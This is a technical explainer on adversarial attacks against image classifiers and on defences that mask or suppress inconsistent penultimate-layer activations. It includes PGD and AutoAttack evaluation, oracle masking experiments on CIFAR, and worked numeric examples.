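# Consistency of activations around an input as a robustness signal in image classifiers

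## Background: activations, adversarial images and how robustness is measured

Activation consistency is how little a classifier's activations, the numbers it computes internally, change when the input image changes slightly. Researchers study it mainly because of adversarial images, which someone has altered too slightly to matter to a person but enough to make the classifier give a wrong label. If some activations change little under such alterations, a classifier might do better by using only those.

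### From pixels to class scores

A colour image is a grid of pixels, and each pixel has three whole numbers from 0 to 255, one each for red, green and blue. Software usually divides these numbers by 255, so every value lies between 0 and 1. An image 32 pixels wide and 32 high is then a list of 3,072 values, written as a vector $x$.

An image classifier is a neural network that turns an image's pixel values into one score per class through a series of layers. A unit in a layer multiplies the numbers from the layer below by a set of weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. In many image networks this function is the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The function's output is the unit's activation for that image. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them, over many passes through a set of labelled images, to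 lower the loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability.

The last layer is purely linear. If $h(x)$ stands for the vector of activations that reach it, the class scores (logits) are

$$f(x) = W\,h(x) + b,$$

where $W$ has one row of weights per class and $b$ one constant per class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. The layer that outputs $h(x)$ is the penultimate layer, and its activations are the features of the image.

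Since the scores depend on the image only through $h(x)$, an alteration that changes the prediction must have changed the penultimate activations. It must have changed them enough that the lead of the correct class $y$ over some other class $k$,

$$f_y(x)-f_k(x)=\sum_j (W_{yj}-W_{kj})\,h_j(x) + b_y-b_k,$$

is no longer positive. The sum runs over individual activations. Some of them may have moved a long way while others hardly moved at all, and the whole interest in consistency rests on that possibility.

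Much of the work on the subject uses ResNet-18, a fairly small network with 18 layers of weights and shortcut connections that add the input of a block of layers to that block's output. Its penultimate layer has 512 activations. Each is the average output of one pattern detector over all positions in the image, and none is ever negative because the averaging follows a ReLU.

Researchers usually test robustness on three collections of labelled photographs. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck), with 10,000 of the images reserved for testing. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in 100 classes. The common version of ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, and networks usually receive them at 224 × 224 pixels.

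### Adversarial images and how to make one

Let $x$ be an image with correct label $y$. An adversarial image $x+\delta$ is one that the network labels as something other than $y$, even though the perturbation $\delta$ stays within a set limit $\epsilon$. The most common limit is that no entry of $\delta$ may exceed $\epsilon$ in absolute value, written $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$. All the images within this distance of $x$ make up its neighbourhood, or epsilon-ball.

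On CIFAR images the usual budget is $\epsilon = 8/255$, which lets an attacker raise or lower each colour value by up to 8 of its 255 steps, about 3% of the range. On ImageNet it is usually 4/255. At 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR image has up to 17 permitted settings, which gives up to roughly $10^{3780}$ distinct pictures. An attacker can't try them all and so needs a search method.

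The standard one is projected gradient descent (PGD). Training holds the images fixed and changes the weights to lower the loss; PGD holds the weights fixed and changes the image to raise it. (The "descent" is on the negative of the loss.) The attacker relies on the gradient, which gives, for each value in the image, the rate at which the loss would rise if that value rose a little. The procedure goes as follows:

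1. Add a random perturbation within the budget to the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the perturbed image.
3. Move every value by a fixed step $\alpha$, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative.
4. Pull back any value that now lies more than $\epsilon$ from the original, or outside the range from 0 to 1. This is the projection. Then return to step 2.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write the update as

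$$\delta^{t} = \mathrm{proj}_S\big(\delta^{t-1} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{\delta} L(f_\theta(x+\delta^{t-1}), y)\big),$$

where $L$ is the loss, $\theta$ the weights of the network and $S$ the set of permitted perturbations. When they attack images during training they take ten steps of 2/255. Suppose a colour value already stands 7 levels above its original and the gradient is still positive. The step takes it to 9, and the projection brings it back to 8. Ten steps cover 20 levels, more than the full width of 16, so a value that starts at the wrong edge of its range can still reach the other.

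Step 3 uses only the sign of the gradient because each value has its own limit on how far it can move. If the loss were exactly linear in the image, the attacker would do best to move every value by the full amount allowed, however small the gain from any single value. Because these gains add up, a weighted sum of 3,072 values, each moved by 8/255 in its worst direction, shifts by about 96 times the average size of a weight. This largely explains why perturbations that people barely notice can have such large effects.

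With a single step of size $\epsilon$ and no random start, the procedure becomes the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) treats FGSM as the minimum test a model must pass to have any meaningful claim to robustness, although passing it is only weak evidence of robustness.

### Adversarial training

The most widely used defence is to train on attacked images. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average worst-case loss small:

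$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\Big].$$

Here $D$ is the distribution of images with their labels. The attacker's problem is the inner maximum, which PGD solves approximately in practice, and the trainer's problem is the outer minimum. For every batch of images, training first runs the attack against the current network and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, a training iteration with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as a regular one.

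In late 2020, RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, a public leaderboard, listed an ordinary network that correctly labelled 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images and 0.00% of attacked ones. The adversarially trained network of Madry and colleagues, who popularised the min-max formula in a 2018 paper, was listed at 87.14% and 44.04%. For a network of ResNet-18 size after plain PGD training, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports 46.95% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images and 23.78% on attacked CIFAR-100 images. A defence that works on activations has to be compared with adversarially trained networks like these, because the 0.00% of an undefended network is very easy to beat.

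Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary images. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 184 robust models with ordinarily trained networks of the same or a closely related architecture and found average losses of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the benchmark.

### What a robustness figure means

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network labels correctly. Robust accuracy, strictly, is the share of test images for which the network gives the correct label to every image in the surrounding epsilon-ball. Researchers can't check every image in the ball, so they run an attack and count the test images on which the attack fails.

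That count is an upper bound on robust accuracy. An attack that stops short of the worst perturbation finds a loss no higher than the true maximum, so it underestimates the risk and overestimates the robust accuracy, as Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) explain in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. An image that survives may be safe, or the attack may have missed a perturbation that changes the prediction. Trying a further attack can therefore lower the figure but never raise it.

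A network's measured robustness can vary enormously with the attack used. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) reports tests of a face-recognition network with a defence meant to protect its training data. The network labelled 95.0% of clean images correctly. Its accuracy was 88.8% under Square Attack, which queries the network without using gradients, and that number alone would have placed it among the most robust classifiers in existence. Under a gradient attack with the same budget, its accuracy was 0.9%. No image was labelled correctly under all the attacks.

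Square Attack is one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, the usual test of robustness since Croce and Hein introduced it in 2020. The others are two versions of PGD that set their own step size and an attack that searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* reports that when Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 published defences, robust accuracy was lower than originally reported in all but one case. It was lower by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and by more than 30 in eight.

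AutoAttack's figures are also upper bounds. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) combined attacks in new ways, and the best combinations matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of 13 defences under the per-value limit. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) describes a run that left out one attack and used a quarter of the test images. It gave figures about 0.5% higher than the leaderboard's, so a gain of half a point between two papers may not reflect a real improvement in robustness.

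Every robustness figure also assumes something about what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights and knows how the defence works. An adaptive attack uses this knowledge to target one particular defence, including anything the defence computes after the image arrives. Two techniques are common. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) handles a defence containing a step without a usable gradient. The attacker runs the step unchanged but replaces it with a smooth substitute, often the identity function, when computing the gradient. Expectation over transformation (EoT) handles randomness by averaging predictions and gradients over many runs on the same image.

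These techniques matter for any defence that probes the received image before classifying it. Croce and colleagues note that RobustBench excludes networks that have zero gradients, behave randomly or run an optimisation at test time, because testing them with a standard attack may greatly overestimate their robustness. A defence based on consistency can easily fall into one of these groups, and a good AutoAttack score is then weak evidence that it is robust.

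### Where the best results stand

Bunzel collected the leaderboard's top entries in July 2026, together with the best accuracy that any ordinarily trained model had reached on the same data:

| Benchmark and budget | Best ordinary model, clean | Most robust model | Its clean accuracy | Its robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 99.50% | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 96.08% | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
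| ImageNet, 4/255 | 91.00% | Swin-L | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The leaderboard has no entries newer than 2024 and is missing at least one better result. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a network with a billion parameters on more than a billion images from the web. On ImageNet, it reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 71.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at the same budget.

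All three leaders in the table use the method from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which suppresses small variations in an adversarially trained network's activations around their mean. That mean is taken across many images, so this differs from stability around one image. Still, changing the activations gave a modest improvement over adversarial training alone. Bartoldson and colleagues had reached 73.71% on CIFAR-10 with the same WideResNet architecture without this step.

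Perfect robustness at 8/255 is probably out of reach because attacks of that size can make the object in an image unclear even to people. Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images on which their best model failed under attack, and judged that 727 of the attacked versions no longer clearly showed the labelled object. Based on answers from three team members, they estimated human accuracy on the full attacked test set at about 90%, close to the plateau that their scaling laws predict for networks with unlimited computing power and data.

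### Robust and non-robust features

Why should a network be so easy to fool in the first place? In 2019 Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed an answer in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, and it has shaped most later talk of stable and unstable activations. They define a feature broadly, as any function that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$, a feature $g$ is useful if it correlates with the label, so that the average of $y\,g(x)$ is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker picks the worst perturbation for each image:

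$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} y\,g(x+\delta)\Big] > 0.$$

A non-robust feature is useful on clean images but fails this second condition. The hypothesis is that photographs contain many such features, faint patterns that people do not notice but that predict the label well. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so the network learns to depend on these patterns, and an attacker can reverse them within the budget.

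In their most striking experiment, they perturbed each training image until an ordinary network assigned it to another class, then labelled it with that class. To a person, the new labels looked wrong, with dogs labelled as cats and ships as frogs. A new network trained on these images still classified normal, correctly labelled test images far better than chance, so the perturbations must have carried patterns that correlate with the classes in normal images. In a companion experiment, they built a training set that kept only the features an adversarially trained network relied on. Ordinary training on that set produced a network with considerable robustness.

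The hypothesis gives some reason to hope that a network's activations divide into trustworthy and untrustworthy ones, but it does not establish this. The definition concerns averages over a whole distribution of images, and a single unit in the penultimate layer may well combine robust and non-robust patterns in one number.

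## What it means for an activation to be consistent

A short paper from Imperial College London gives the clearest definition of a consistent activation. Ozfatura, Hameed and colleagues (2021), in *Less is More*, take a clean image $x$ and an attacked version $\tilde{x}$ within distance $\epsilon$ of it. For each activation $i$ in the penultimate layer, they compute the deviation

$$\sigma_i = |h_i(\tilde{x}) - h_i(x)|.$$

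The proposed method then weights the activations before the final linear layer, giving less weight to those with larger deviations. The weights differ from image to image but do not depend on the predicted class.

A deviation belongs to one attack, and another attack on the same image may move other activations. The paper therefore also has a stricter condition that covers every attack within the budget. Activation $i$ is consistent if

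$$|h_i(\hat{x}) - h_i(\tilde{x})| \le \beta \quad \text{for every pair } \hat{x}, \tilde{x} \text{ in the epsilon-ball around } x,$$

where $\beta$ is some small number. In other words, the highest and lowest values that the activation takes anywhere in the ball differ by at most $\beta$. One attack with a deviation above $\beta$ is enough to show that an activation is inconsistent, but a small deviation under one attack does not show that it is consistent. If a classifier keeps only the consistent activations, all images in the neighbourhood look nearly the same to its final layer. Ozfatura and colleagues call what is left a consensus representation.

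The paper gives no value for $\beta$, and a single value would be hard to justify because doubling a unit's output and halving the weights applied to it doubles its deviation without changing any class score. In their experiments, Ozfatura and colleagues instead rank the activations by deviation and set the top $k$ to zero, a step called latent masking, with $k = 50$ out of 512 in the main test. Whether a unit is kept then depends on how much the other units deviate. A unit that outputs zero everywhere in the ball has no deviation, so it always counts as consistent, although it adds nothing to any class score.

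### A five-unit example

Suppose the penultimate layer has five units and there are two classes. The score of class A is the activation of unit 1. The score of class B is 0.5 times the activation of unit 3 plus 1.5 times the activation of unit 4.

| Unit | Clean image | Attacked image | Deviation | Weight for A | Weight for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
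| 3 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |

On the clean image, A scores 3.0 and B scores 0.75, so the network correctly answers A. On the attacked image, A scores 2.8 and B scores 0.7 + 3.15 = 3.85, so the answer changes to B. The attack shifts the difference between the two scores by 3.3 points, 3.15 of which come from unit 4. Setting unit 4 to zero lowers B to 0.7 and restores the correct answer. The same mask doesn't affect the clean image, where unit 4 is already zero. Masking unit 5 as well would change nothing, because it contributes to neither score.

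If we keep all ten activations and change only the weights, we can let A score unit 1 plus unit 5, and B score 2.2 times unit 3 plus 1.5 times unit 4. The network still classifies the clean image correctly, by 3.8 to 3.3. Under attack, B wins by 6.23 to 2.9, and it still wins by 3.08 to 2.9 after we mask unit 4. Masking unit 5 as well leaves B ahead on the attacked image, by 3.08 to 2.8, and makes the network misclassify the clean image as B, by 3.3 to 3.0. Unit 3, one of the two steadiest units in the layer, is steady evidence for the wrong class. The network classified the clean image correctly only because of unit 5, which the attack almost erases.

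So a consistency score tells a defender how far a piece of evidence moves and nothing about which class it favours. Small movements can also add up. Let $C$ be the set of consistent activations, and suppose the defender knows it. Anywhere in the ball, the lead of class $y$ over class $k$, computed from $C$ alone, can differ from its value on the clean image by at most

$$\beta \sum_{i \in C} |W_{yi} - W_{ki}|.$$

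If the lead on the clean image is larger than this limit for every other class $k$, no attack within the budget can change the answer. With the original weights, $C$ = {1, 2, 3} and $\beta = 0.2$, the limit is 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3, well below the lead of 2.25. The limit can be much larger in a real layer. If 462 units survive the mask, the weights for two classes differ by 0.1 on average and $\beta$ is 0.1, an attacker could in principle shift the lead by 4.6 without moving any activation by more than 0.1.

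### Worst-case and sampled consistency

Checking the strict condition means finding the highest and lowest values of each of 512 activations over the whole ball. That takes 1,024 searches per image, and a gradient search can stop short of the true extreme. Adding random noise to the image a few times and recording how much each activation moves takes far less computation, but it measures the typical movement under noise, which can be very different from the full range over the ball.

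Suppose a unit outputs a weighted sum of a CIFAR image's 3,072 values, with every weight of size $w$. The worst perturbation at 8/255 shifts this sum by about $96w$. If each value instead moves by 8/255 in a random direction, most of the changes cancel and the sum typically shifts by about $\sqrt{3072} \times (8/255)\,w$, or $1.7w$. The worst perturbation therefore moves the unit about 55 times as far as random noise does, although both change every value by the same amount, and random sampling is very unlikely to find a perturbation close to the worst one. Real units are not plain sums and the ratio will differ from unit to unit, but a worst-case claim can't rest on random samples alone. However, an activation that is consistent over the whole ball is also steady under any noise that stays inside the ball.

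### Consistency compared with importance to a class

Other methods suppress activations according to how much they matter to a class. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2021) studied channels, the pattern detectors whose averaged outputs are the penultimate activations. For the test images of one CIFAR-10 class, they counted how often each of the 512 channels in the last block of a ResNet-18 was active, meaning above 1% of the largest channel. In an ordinary network, attacked images often activated channels that clean images rarely activated, and they activated the common ones less. Adversarial training brought the two patterns closer together, but attacked images still activated roughly 150 of the channels that clean images activated least.

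Their remedy, channel-wise activation suppressing (CAS), attaches a small linear classifier to the layer and multiplies each channel by that classifier's weight for a class. CAS uses the correct class during training and the small classifier's predicted class at test time, when the correct class is unknown.

The five-unit example shows how CAS can reinforce a mistake. Suppose the small classifier has the same weights as the original final layer. It predicts B on the attacked image, so CAS multiplies unit 1 by zero and unit 4 by 1.5. A's score drops to zero and B's lead grows. A mask based on deviations removes unit 4 whatever the network predicts. Ozfatura and colleagues distinguish their approach from CAS by this independence from the prediction.

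Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *CIFS*, tried to make class importance safer. Their method, channel-wise importance-based feature selection, works in three steps:

1. A small probe network makes a first guess from the layer's activations.
2. The method takes the two classes with the highest scores and computes how fast the sum of those scores would rise if a channel's activation rose a little. This gradient is the channel's relevance.
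3. A function turns the relevances into multipliers that are never negative and lie close to zero for channels with negative relevance, and the layer's activations pass on to the rest of the network after multiplication.

The method uses two classes because an attack often pushes the correct class only into second place. For an adversarially trained ResNet-18 under a 20-step PGD attack, the correct class came first for 46.6% of images but was among the top two for 71.7%. When Yan and colleagues used only the top class, the final answer was wrong whenever the attack made the first guess wrong. With two classes, an attack aimed only at the first guess left the first guess right for 48.7% of images and the final answer right for 55.0%. An attack that could also target the final answer lowered its accuracy to 51.2%.

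They also attacked CAS in this way, trying seven ways to divide the attack between the small classifiers and the final output and keeping the lowest accuracy. Bai and colleagues had reported that CAS raised accuracy under the 20-step attack from 46.5% to 48.9%. Under the stronger search and 100 steps, a network with CAS scored 43.2%, compared with 44.7% for a network with no mask and 48.7% for one with CIFS.

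That lead did not survive AutoAttack. Kim, Cho and colleagues, in *Feature Separation and Recalibration for Adversarial Robustness*, trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with plain adversarial training and with three ways of adjusting the activations, including their own (FSR):

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 85.02% | 44.11% |
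| with CAS | 85.78% | 44.23% |
| with CIFS | 79.87% | 43.94% |
| with FSR | 81.46% | 46.41% |

In this comparison class importance brought essentially no robustness, and CIFS cost five points of clean accuracy.

### Learned separation and dataset-wide suppression

FSR doesn't measure movement either, because it processes the received image in a single pass, with no perturbed copies. A separation network uses the image's activations to give each unit a score between robust and non-robust. It is trained so that the robust part of the activations leads to the correct class and the non-robust part leads to the most likely wrong class. A second network then adjusts the non-robust part so that it also leads to the correct class, and the classifier uses the sum of both parts. The scores predict which units an attack has corrupted, based on attacks seen in training.

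Kim and colleagues also tested the parts separately under AutoAttack. Accuracy was 45.8% with the robust part alone and 28.4% with the non-robust part alone. The second figure is nearly three times the 10% expected from guessing, even though training had pushed the non-robust part towards the wrong class. After adjustment, the non-robust part gave 44.5%. Units that an attack disturbs can evidently still carry much information about the right class, and a mask that sets them to zero discards it.

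*MeanSparse*, which produced the leaderboard's top entries, uses a fixed rule. It computes the mean and standard deviation of each channel in one pass through the training set. It then replaces any value within a set multiple of the standard deviation from the mean with the mean itself, and leaves all other values unchanged. On ImageNet this added about 2.6 points of accuracy under AutoAttack. The output is constant inside the threshold, so the gradient there is zero. Networks train badly through such a step, so the method adds it only after training. The zero gradient also gives gradient attacks less information to use, so some of the measured gain may come from a weakened attack.

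The *MeanSparse* rule does almost the opposite of latent masking. Suppose units 2 and 4 in the example both have a training mean of 0.1 and a threshold of 0.5. *MeanSparse* sets unit 2 to 0.1 for both images, which erases the small difference between them. It keeps unit 4's attacked value of 2.1, because that is more than 0.5 from the mean. Latent masking removes unit 4 and leaves unit 2 unchanged.

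### Training the whole network to be stable

Instead of selecting stable activations in a finished network, one can train the network so that its outputs move less. Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016), in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*, add a second term to the training loss:

$$L = L_0(x) + \alpha\, D\big(f(x), f(x')\big).$$

Here $L_0$ is the usual loss on the clean image, $x'$ is a copy with random Gaussian noise, $D$ measures the distance between the two outputs, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the stability term. Without the first term, a network could minimize the loss by giving the same output for every image. Zheng and colleagues wanted networks to handle compressed, resized and cropped images, not adversarial attacks. They also warn that robustness to one kind of perturbation does not carry over to others.

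*Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (Khazem, 2026) adds a requirement on the correct class's lead over its strongest rival. Training penalises the network when this lead is less than 1, and also when the network's predictions for an image and for a noisy, blurred copy differ. A short theorem motivates combining the two penalties. Suppose that near an image the lead over any rival changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and that the lead is $\gamma$. Then no perturbation shorter than $\gamma / L$ can change the prediction, provided it stays within the region where $L$ applies. This applies the reasoning behind the limit for consistent activations above to the whole network. On CIFAR-100, the training raised the average lead from 2.31 to 3.64 and lowered the estimated sensitivity from 4.87 to 3.52, so the ratio of lead to sensitivity rose from 0.47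 to 1.03.

That sensitivity is an average over ten noisy copies of each image, whereas the theorem requires the worst-case value. Khazem acknowledges that small changes under sampled perturbations do not imply a small worst-case constant. The experiments measure accuracy under blur, noise, weather effects and similar corruptions, but include no adversarial attacks.

Stability training changes the weights once, for all images. The method of Ozfatura and colleagues assumes that even a well-trained network has unstable activations, that these differ from image to image, and that looking for them in each new image is worthwhile.

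### The argument in four premises

The case for classifying from consistent activations can be set out as follows:

1. An attack disturbs some activations far more than others.
2. The activations that it leaves nearly unchanged are enough to identify the right class.
3. A defender can find those activations from the received image alone.
4. An attacker who knows the rule cannot make evidence for the wrong class consistent.

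If all four assumptions hold, a classifier that uses only consistent activations will withstand attacks that fool the full network. Ozfatura and colleagues argue explicitly for the first three. They do not state the fourth, about informed attackers, but a claim of white-box robustness requires it.

Ranking activations by how far they move would be pointless if attacks moved them all by the same amount, but there is fairly good evidence that attacks act unevenly. In the adversarially trained network that Yan and colleagues examined, about 150 of the 512 channels, all of them counting against the correct class, were much more active on attacked images than on clean ones. *Improving robustness of convolutional neural networks using element-wise activation scaling* (2023) reports that attacks also change only some of the elements within a channel. (The same paper's 82.35% accuracy for a ResNet-18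 under one attack deserves suspicion, since the far larger network at the top of the leaderboard reaches 75.28% under AutoAttack.) However, the plots of Yan and colleagues show averages over many images of a class, while deviations are measured for one image at a time. The attacks were also not designed to spread their effect evenly.

As the altered example shows, whether the undisturbed activations are enough to classify an image correctly has to be tested. The best evidence that they are comes from an oracle experiment, which used the clean image to identify the most disturbed activations. Masking the top 50 raised accuracy on attacked images from about 47% to above 80%, but only in a network trained with such masks.

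Without an oracle, the defender has only the attacked image. The clean image lies within $\epsilon$ of it, so it belongs to the attacked image's epsilon-ball. Any activation that the attack moved by more than $\beta$ therefore fails the strict condition around the attacked image too, and a thorough enough search of the ball would expose it. Random noise would probably miss it, given the 55-fold gap above. But a thorough search may also reject useful activations that were steady near the clean image, because the ball around the attacked image reaches up to $2\epsilon$ from the clean one.

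The same reasoning limits an informed attacker facing a perfect search, because evidence that the attack has just created can never pass the consistency test. Practical defences search imperfectly, so an attacker can look for an image around which unit 4 stays at 2.1 for every perturbation the defence tries. Ozfatura and colleagues tested their defences only with PGD attacks of 20 and 40 steps, and we learn little from doubling the steps about how the defences would handle an attack with a different aim. Even against a perfect search, an attacker can move many activations by less than $\beta$ each, or choose a perturbation around which unit 1 varies widely, so that the defence itself discards the best evidence for the right class.

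## Masking inconsistent activations when the clean image is known

Ozfatura and colleagues tested whether the consistent activations are enough to identify the class by using an oracle, which has both the clean and the attacked image. The oracle computes how far each penultimate-layer activation moved between the two images and passes on only a list of the $k$ that moved most. If a classifier does badly even with this list, there is little point in trying to reconstruct it from the received image alone.

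### The oracle experiment

The network was a ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10 for 120 epochs with ten-step PGD attacks at 8/255. In both training and testing, latent masking zeroed the 50 activations with the largest deviations for each attacked image. The test attacks took 20 steps. The clean version of each test image received the same mask as its attacked version.

With the masks, which removed about one activation in ten, the network correctly labelled 81.63% of attacked images and 83.18% of clean ones. A ResNet-18 after plain adversarial training correctly labelled 47.33% of attacked images and 84.68% of clean ones. Masking therefore closed almost the whole gap between clean and robust accuracy.

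Ozfatura and colleagues then varied $k$ and the amount of label smoothing, a change to the training targets. With smoothing $\gamma = 0.1$ and ten classes, the network should give the correct class a probability of 0.91 instead of 1, and each other class 0.01. They expected this to help because overconfident training ties each image to its own particular features, so that images of the same class may end up relying on different ones. The CIFAR-10 results, with robust accuracy before clean accuracy, were:

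| Label smoothing | k = 50 | k = 75 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.63 / 83.18 | 84.7 / 86.06 | 81.17 / 84.15 |
| 0.05 | 83.35 / 82.66 | 78.1 / 80 | 83.83 / 84.06 |
| 0.1 | 89.02 / 89.45 | 88.76 / 86.03 | 86.91 / 86.27 |
| 0.15 | 83.17 / 80.81 | 82.73 / 83.99 | 87.31 / 86.04 |

The best robust accuracy, 89.02%, is high for such a small network and close to the roughly 90% that Bartoldson and colleagues estimated for people on attacked CIFAR-10 images. Robust accuracy doesn't change steadily with $k$. Going from 50 to 75 masked activations raised it by three points without smoothing and lowered it by five points with smoothing of 0.05. With only one result per setting, we can't tell how much of this is chance variation between training runs. The 89.02% may also be partly luck, since it is the best of twelve test results.

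On CIFAR-100, plain adversarial training gave 23.87% robust and 58.97% clean accuracy. With oracle masks, robust accuracy ranged from 40.34% to 60.55%. The best setting masked 100 activations without smoothing and had a clean accuracy of 66.91%, about six points above its robust accuracy. With 50 masked activations and no smoothing, the gap between clean and robust accuracy was 16 points.

Clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 was higher than under plain adversarial training in 11 of the 12 settings, by up to 11 points. Perhaps masking makes the training attacks less harmful, so the network loses less clean accuracy in learning to resist them. But the clean figures also depend on the oracle, which requires an attacked copy of each clean image to mask it. Standard PGD uses the correct label to make that copy, and someone classifying a new photograph has neither the copy nor the label.

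### Using the mask only in training or only at test time

Two further runs on CIFAR-10 applied the mask at one stage only:

| Mask in training | Mask at test time | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 47.33% | 84.68% |
| Yes | Yes | 81.63% | 83.18% |
| Yes | No | 44.66% | 80.31% |
| No | Yes | 39.3% | 84.54% |

The third row shows that training with masks doesn't make a network robust on its own. Without the oracle at test time, the network does slightly worse than one trained without masks.

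The last row is a bigger problem for the simplest explanation of why masking should work, which is that an attack adds false evidence to a few activations and removing them lets the true evidence determine the answer. In the five-unit example, setting unit 4 to zero restored the correct answer without retraining. Here the same operation lowered robust accuracy by eight points.

The arithmetic of the final layer shows how this can happen. Setting activation $j$ to zero on the attacked image $\tilde{x}$ takes

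$$(W_{yj} - W_{kj})\,h_j(\tilde{x})$$

away from the lead of the correct class $y$ over a rival $k$. If the activation favours the rival, this helps. If it favours the correct class, masking removes whatever support the attack has left. Suppose an attack lowers a unit that supports the correct class from 3.0 to 1.2 and raises one that supports the rival from 0 to 0.8, both with weight 1. The correct class still leads by 0.4. But the first unit has moved further, so a mask for one unit deletes it, and the rival wins by 0.8.

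*Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) studied attacks on ordinary ImageNet networks by removing the perturbation from one small region of the image at a time and recording how the class scores changed. In some regions the perturbation mainly lowered the correct class's score, in others it mainly raised the wrong class's score, and in the rest it did both.

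The clean accuracy in the last row also bears on the premise that attacks disturb some activations far more than others. With the 50 most-moved activations masked, the remaining 462 classified 84.54% of clean images correctly but only 39.3% of attacked ones. The mask was the same for both versions of an image, so the 45-point difference comes entirely from changes in those 462 activations. The damage in this network therefore isn't confined to the top 50, which is consistent with the roughly 150 overactive channels that Yan and colleagues found.

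Ozfatura and colleagues attribute the drop to what the network learns from each kind of training. They think plain adversarial training leads the network to memorise inconsistent activations, which are useful on attacked images but may act as noise on clean ones, while training with masks makes it concentrate on what clean and attacked images have in common. This is plausible, and it can also explain the 44.66% in the third row, because without the mask an attacker can push activations to levels the final layer rarely received in training. But if it is right, the activations that move most can be good evidence under attack. The benefit of masking then depends on retraining, and we need to know what the network learns from the masks.

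### Whether the attack took account of the mask

Ozfatura and colleagues do not state whether the attack's gradients passed through the mask, or whether the oracle recomputed the mask after every step. If the attack targeted the unmasked network, 81.63% measures only how well the mask works against images designed to fool that network. An attacker who targeted the masked network could move 50 unimportant activations far enough to fill the mask, and move hundreds of others slightly less.

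The results give some reason to suspect that the attack was weak. In five of the twelve CIFAR-10 settings, robust accuracy was higher than clean accuracy, by up to 2.7 points. With the mask held fixed, an attacker could always submit the clean image unchanged, so a competent attack should never leave the masked network more accurate than it is on clean images.

Evaluations that try to account for the defence can also fail. *On Adaptive Attacks* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke thirteen published defences whose designers had attempted adaptive attacks of their own. The missing detail, whether the gradients passed through the mask, also affects how to interpret the 39.3% result. If they did, part of the eight-point drop may come from the attack targeting the remaining activations instead.

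### Information carried by the mask

Higher accuracy on attacked images than on clean ones has another known cause. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, saw it in an ImageNet network trained and tested on FGSM attacks. FGSM uses the correct label to make a simple, predictable change to the image, and they concluded that the network had learned to recognise the label from that change, which they called label leaking. The effect disappeared when they used attacks that took many steps or did not use the correct label.

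In the oracle experiment, the pixels are unlikely to leak the label because PGD takes many steps. However, the mask is computed from the clean image and from an attack that uses the correct label, so its pattern may reveal the class, and a network trained with such masks can learn to infer the class from it. A mask that removes 50 of 512 activations can take about $10^{70}$ forms, enough to encode about 232 bits, while identifying one of ten classes takes only 3.3 bits.

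In an extreme case, the oracle can give perfect clean and robust accuracy even when the network's clean activations contain no useful evidence. Suppose a network has two units, both of which output 1.0 on every clean image. Class A scores minus the activation of unit 1, and class B scores minus the activation of unit 2, so every clean image ends in a tie. To attack an image labelled A, PGD raises unit 1 and lowers unit 2. Suppose units can rise further than they can fall, so that unit 1 goes to 1.5 and unit 2 to 0.8. Without a mask, B wins by 0.7. The oracle sets unit 1 to zero because it moved most, so A scores 0, B scores −0.8 and the answer is correct. The same mask also gives the correct answer on the clean image. For images labelled B, the two units swap roles.

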